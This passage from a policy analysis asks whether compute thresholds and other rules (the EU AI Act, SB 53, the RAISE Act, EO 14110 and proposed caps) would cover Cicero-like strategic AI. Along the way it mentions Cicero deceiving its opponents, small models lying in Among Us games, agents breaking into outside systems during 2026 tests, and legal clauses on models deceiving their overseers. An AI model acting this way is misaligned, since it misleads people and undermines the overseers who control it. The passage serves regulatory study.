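Deception also adds little to the challenge to a fixed compute cap. The small models in these games were mostly evasive, clumsy or reluctant liars, and nothing in the results suggests that they could resist correction or cause severe harm. The cap would be just as vulnerable if they never lied, because the agents that broke into other organizations' computers in 2026 did so mainly through persistence and technical skill. If developers learn to train such agents using less than 10^24 FLOP, the cap will no longer prevent their development.

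## How compute rules treat narrow strategic systems

No compute threshold now in force covers Cicero. Most would still exclude it if Meta had used fifty times as much compute, because they apply only to general-purpose models. The proposed international caps depend less on what a model can do, and one of them would probably have required Meta to get permission before training Cicero.

The table uses the earlier best guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for Cicero's training compute:

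| Rule | Does it cover Cicero? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models (10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output) | No | Narrowness; compute is probably too low as well |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk (10^25 FLOP) | No | Narrowness and compute |
| California's SB 53 (10^26 operations) | No | Narrowness and compute |
| New York's RAISE Act (10^26 operations) | No | Narrowness and compute |
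| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 (10^26 operations) | No | Narrowness and compute |
| Miotti's safeguards (10^21 FLOP) | Yes | Compute |
| Approval under Scher and colleagues (10^22 FLOP) | Probably, if inspectors add up all its networks | Compute |
| Bans under Miotti and under Scher and colleagues (10^24 FLOP) | No | Compute |
| Chip limit under Scher and colleagues (16 H100s) | Yes, for the cluster Meta used | Speed and memory of the chips |
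| Aguirre's cap (10^27 FLOP) | No | Compute |

### What the EU counts as general-purpose

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check directly, so the European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, uses a rule of thumb. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data typically takes about this much compute to train. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

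Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model trained with less is general-purpose if it can competently do many. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games. This model falls outside the definition because it can't produce language, and its narrow range of tasks supports the same conclusion.

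Cicero produces language, so a better comparison is the Commission's example of a speech-transcription model, also trained with 10^24 FLOP. That model generates text and exceeds the compute figure, but the Commission would leave it out if it only does transcription well. A Cicero trained with fifty times the compute would be in the same position.

The highest estimate for Cicero, 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is slightly above the EU figure, but it is the total for many separate networks. The dialogue model, which writes the messages, accounts for about 5 × 10^21 FLOP of the best guess and about 3 × 10^22 of the highest estimate. The network that evaluates positions may have used more compute, but it can't write. Neither network would meet the Commission's criterion on its own.

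In its public consultation, the Commission proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which Cicero as a whole probably exceeds. It raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples, which universities and non-profit groups had built for research, did not represent the kind of model the law should cover.

DipLLM, the Diplomacy program that Xu and colleagues built on Meta's Llama 3, is a harder case. Its base model is general-purpose and took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DipLLM's fine-tuning used roughly one seven-thousandth. A developer could therefore turn a general model into a skilled negotiator or liar without taking on any of these duties. This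 is a bigger gap in the EU's compute rules than the exclusion of Cicero, because the modified model may keep many of its general abilities.

The EU's second threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can't designate a narrow system, however harmful, because the rule covers only general-purpose models.

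These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The guidelines themselves are not binding, and a court could define "general-purpose" differently.

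### American definitions and the mention of deception

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier models", which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cicero is too specialized to meet this definition, and the threshold is about 5,000 times its training compute. Unlike the EU rules, the definition gives officials no way to include a capable general model trained with less compute.

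New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, did not require a model to be general. It applied to any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute to train, so a chess engine trained with that much compute would have counted. The bill also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which partly addressed the problem of inexpensive models that learn from expensive ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

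Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" that posed serious risks to security, the economy or public health. A model could qualify by being able to escape human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation, but it also had to have broad training data, tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. Cicero did not meet this definition, because its largest network has 2.7 billion parameters and it only plays Diplomacy.

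Even without those conditions, the order's clause on deception would not have covered Cicero. The clause concerned systems that deceive the people responsible for controlling them, and Cicero misled only its opponents in a game. SB 53 similarly requires developers to report when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

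### Narrow AI under the proposed caps

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues encourages narrow AI but doesn't automatically exempt narrow systems from its compute limits. Under Article IV, the coalition's technical body may make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow training above the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold, or make approval the default for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

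The developer of a game program trained with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to submit all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to agree in writing. The program could use only techniques on an approved list. AlphaGo Zero, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed this permission. Its developers might also have had to wait for the technical body to approve their method, since it was new.

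Whether Cicero would have needed approval depends partly on whether inspectors count its training runs separately or together. The agreement defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, explicitly including self-play, and Cicero's networks went through many of these. On the best guesses, pretraining and fine-tuning the dialogue model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and self-play took about the same. Each is below 10^22 FLOP, but together they total about that much. Counting separately trained networks one by one would let developers avoid approval by dividing a system into parts. If inspectors added the networks together instead, the rule would have to specify which parts belong to the same system, including any that another developer had trained earlier.

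DipLLM would more easily fall outside the agreement's restrictions. The agreement limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. DipLLM's fine-tuning took about a thousandth of that, which is also below the level that requires approval.

### The limit on chips

The draft agreement measures its limit on unmonitored chips, 16 H100s, partly by speed. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. Meta fine-tuned Cicero's dialogue model on 256 V100s, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second in the same 16-bit number format. The comparison is therefore

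256 × 125 = 32,000 trillion operations per second

32,000 / 989 ≈ 32 H100s

Meta's cluster had about twice the permitted speed. The 448 chips that *DipLLM* reports for self-play are equivalent to about 57 H100s, three and a half times the limit.

The agreement also limits memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, which is stricter than the speed limit for old chips. V100s came with either 16 or 32 gigabytes. The speed limit would allow a developer to keep 126 of them outside a monitored facility, but the memory limit would allow only 80 of the 16-gigabyte version or 40 of the 32-gigabyte version. Even the 56 V100s that Cicero apparently used to play a league game would have exceeded the memory limit if they were the 32-gigabyte version and Meta had networked them.

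These rules would not stop someone from building Cicero today. Sixteen H100s have half the speed of Meta's 256 V100s, so at 40 per cent of peak speed they could do the same fine-tuning in roughly two days instead of one. With the faster 8-bit format and 50 per cent of peak speed that Scher and colleagues assume, training all of Cicero would take about 15 days instead of the five weeks estimated earlier. The developer would be breaking the rules if the total counted as one run above 10^22 FLOP, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips.

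The limit works much better against a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take about two years. For Cicero's training to take that long at 40 per cent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the limit would have to be less than one H100, and regulators would be monitoring individual workstations. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit to eight H100s, which would only double Cicero's training time.

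### Whether compute is good enough as a first filter

Hooker doubts that compute is a good measure of risk, partly because of the limits of scaling laws, the formulas that relate training compute to performance. These formulas predict how accurately a model will guess the next word, but they are much less reliable for predicting particular abilities, such as writing malicious code. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run with better data, instructions or access to tools, using little or no extra training compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

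Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before training, measure it cheaply and check it from outside the company, and because a developer can't easily reduce it without giving something up. Using a lot of compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small companies.

How good a proxy needs to be depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose p is the probability that a model with a given amount of compute is dangerous, h is the harm that acting on a dangerous model would prevent, and c is the cost of acting on a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile if

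p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + h)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm. If notification and testing cost $1 million, they are worthwhile for any model with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. If prohibiting a harmless model costs society $1 billion, prohibition is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds about 9 per cent. Compute may be good enough for deciding which models to test but far too crude for deciding which to prohibit.

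On thresholds, Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger, and the EU rules address some of Hooker's remaining concerns. The Commission can designate capable models below 10^25 FLOP, accept evidence that a model above that threshold is less capable than presumed, and adjust the threshold as technology changes. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to SB 53 because its definition has no equivalent way to include a dangerous general model below 10^26 operations.

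Hooker's objection is stronger against a ban. Supporters of caps can still reply that h is human extinction, so even a small p is enough. Scher and colleagues argue this way when they call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Their case for a ban at 10^24 FLOP therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe from general-purpose models above that level. Cicero provides no evidence about that probability. It also doesn't show that the filter misses something catastrophic, which would be a serious failure even if false alarms did little harm.

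### Lower limits and rules based on use

Other rules might catch what compute limits miss. One way to compare them is to apply each to Cicero, to a poker bot such as Pluribus, and to a harmless chess engine that learns through self-play on the scale of AlphaGo Zero:

| Remedy | Cicero | Poker bot | Chess engine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10^22 FLOP | Probably caught | Missed | Caught | Stops the training of most useful language models |
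| Rules based on use | Allowed as a game; restricted in some other uses | Allowed as a game | Allowed | Many harms come to light only after use begins |
| High-risk status for any system capable of deception | Caught | Caught | Missed | Covers harmless bots and nearly all chatbots |
| Duty to disclose that one is an AI | Caught, except in research | Probably caught when it plays unsuspecting people | Exempt if this is obvious | Small, but so is the protection |
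| Limits on research into general AI | Allowed, unless its method has wider uses | Allowed | Allowed | Intrusive monitoring of researchers |

Lowering the limit would restrict the three systems in the wrong order, because the first to be prohibited would be the chess engine, which doesn't communicate with people. To cover Pluribus, a regulator would have to set the limit below 10^18 operations, which a single H100 can perform in 17 minutes at full speed. Even a limit of 10^22 FLOP would prohibit developers from training equivalents of all six small language models whose compute the previous section estimated, from Llama-3.2-3B upwards.

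A separate threshold for strategic systems would do no better. Executive Order 14110 set one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But the compute a game program uses depends mostly on how many positions it has to search and how much work it takes to evaluate each one.

Rules based on use apply regardless of compute. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, starting with harmful manipulation and deception. This ban would very likely cover the hypothetical fraud system described earlier, whatever its size. It would not cover Cicero, because losing a board game is not the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent.

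The AI Act also classifies some uses as high-risk, including recruitment, managing workers and credit scoring. A program like Cicero that negotiated pay with job applicants might well count, but one that haggled with a parts supplier probably would not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that amendments adopted in May postponed the rules for these uses to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

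This approach puts the regulatory burden on uses that could hurt someone and leaves chess engines alone. Its weakness is that it can apply too late. A ban on fraud does little to stop a criminal already prepared to break the law, although it gives the authorities a further ground for action. For supporters of caps, the more serious problem is that the general-purpose agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, before the question of customer use arose.

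### High-risk status for deceptive systems

Park and colleagues propose classifying every system capable of deception as at least high-risk. In the EU, high-risk status brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under this proposal, Meta would have had to meet these duties for Cicero despite its low compute.

The proposal would also cover Pluribus, because it bluffs. It would probably not cover the chess engine, because chess has no hidden information to bluff about. But a poker bot that plays against willing opponents is no more dangerous than a chess engine. Poker players accept that others will bluff, so a regulator who required risk assessments for every bluff would be spending effort on behavior that the game allows.

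A category that includes every system capable of deception would include almost every chatbot, since even the small general-purpose models in the *Among Us* experiments could give misleading answers, however badly, when their role required it. Regulators would then need another test to decide which systems to examine first, and they might well use compute.

A narrower version would keep the useful part of the idea. It could apply only to systems that mislead people who have not agreed to be misled, or that mislead the people responsible for overseeing them. The second condition is close to the clauses in Executive Order 14110 and SB 53, but without a compute threshold it would also cover small general-purpose agents. Regulators would still need reliable tests, which are hard to design. Cicero's deception, for example, appeared only when someone compared its promises with its later moves.

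### Telling people that they face a program

Park and colleagues also support laws that require AI systems to identify themselves. The EU has had one since 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50 of the AI Act requires its provider to design it so that they learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty applies regardless of how much compute the system used, and it covers open-source systems too.

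Meta's league trial, in which nobody knew that Cicero was playing, would probably still be legal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt systems that exist solely for scientific research. They give the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, which is much like Meta's trial. Research ethics and data-protection rules would still apply. If webDiplomacy then kept Cicero as an ordinary opponent, the exemption would end and players would have to be told that it was an AI.

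The duty may also cover a poker bot, even though the bot never speaks. The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions, which arguably includes a bot raising in response to a person's bet. The duty does not apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. According to the law firm Covington, an earlier draft suggested that AI characters in video games might meet this test. A chess program with a "play the computer" button should easily meet it.

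The guidelines would matter most for a commercial successor to Cicero. An AI agent that negotiates or concludes contracts must disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. If its provider can't predict when it will interact with a person, the agent must identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

This disclosure rule imposes little burden, and people who knew they might be facing Cicero were wary, which suggests that the rule has some effect. Disclosure helps people decide how much to trust what a program tells them, but it does not reduce the program's advantage in planning.

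### Restricting research

If developers found a way to build broadly capable agents from small networks and clever planning, neither a disclosure rule nor a ban on harmful uses would stop the method from spreading. Limits on research are the only remedy in the table aimed at this possibility.

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to train them outside monitored facilities and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications remains legal if it does not advance general abilities, so studies of poker, chess and Diplomacy would normally be allowed.

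The distinction is hard to apply when a language model is trained on games. Liu and colleagues used games as narrow as Cicero's, but they did so to improve the reasoning of general-purpose models, so their research could well be restricted. Cicero's planning algorithm is less likely to be restricted, since it needs an exact simulator and a score. A regulator would have to judge what a method could do in other domains, often before anyone had tried it there.

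Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. To enforce the limits, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that such monitoring is conceivable. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. In the agreement's commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary hardware could be hard to detect. If small systems with clever planning are a route to general agency, such researchers are the most likely to find it.
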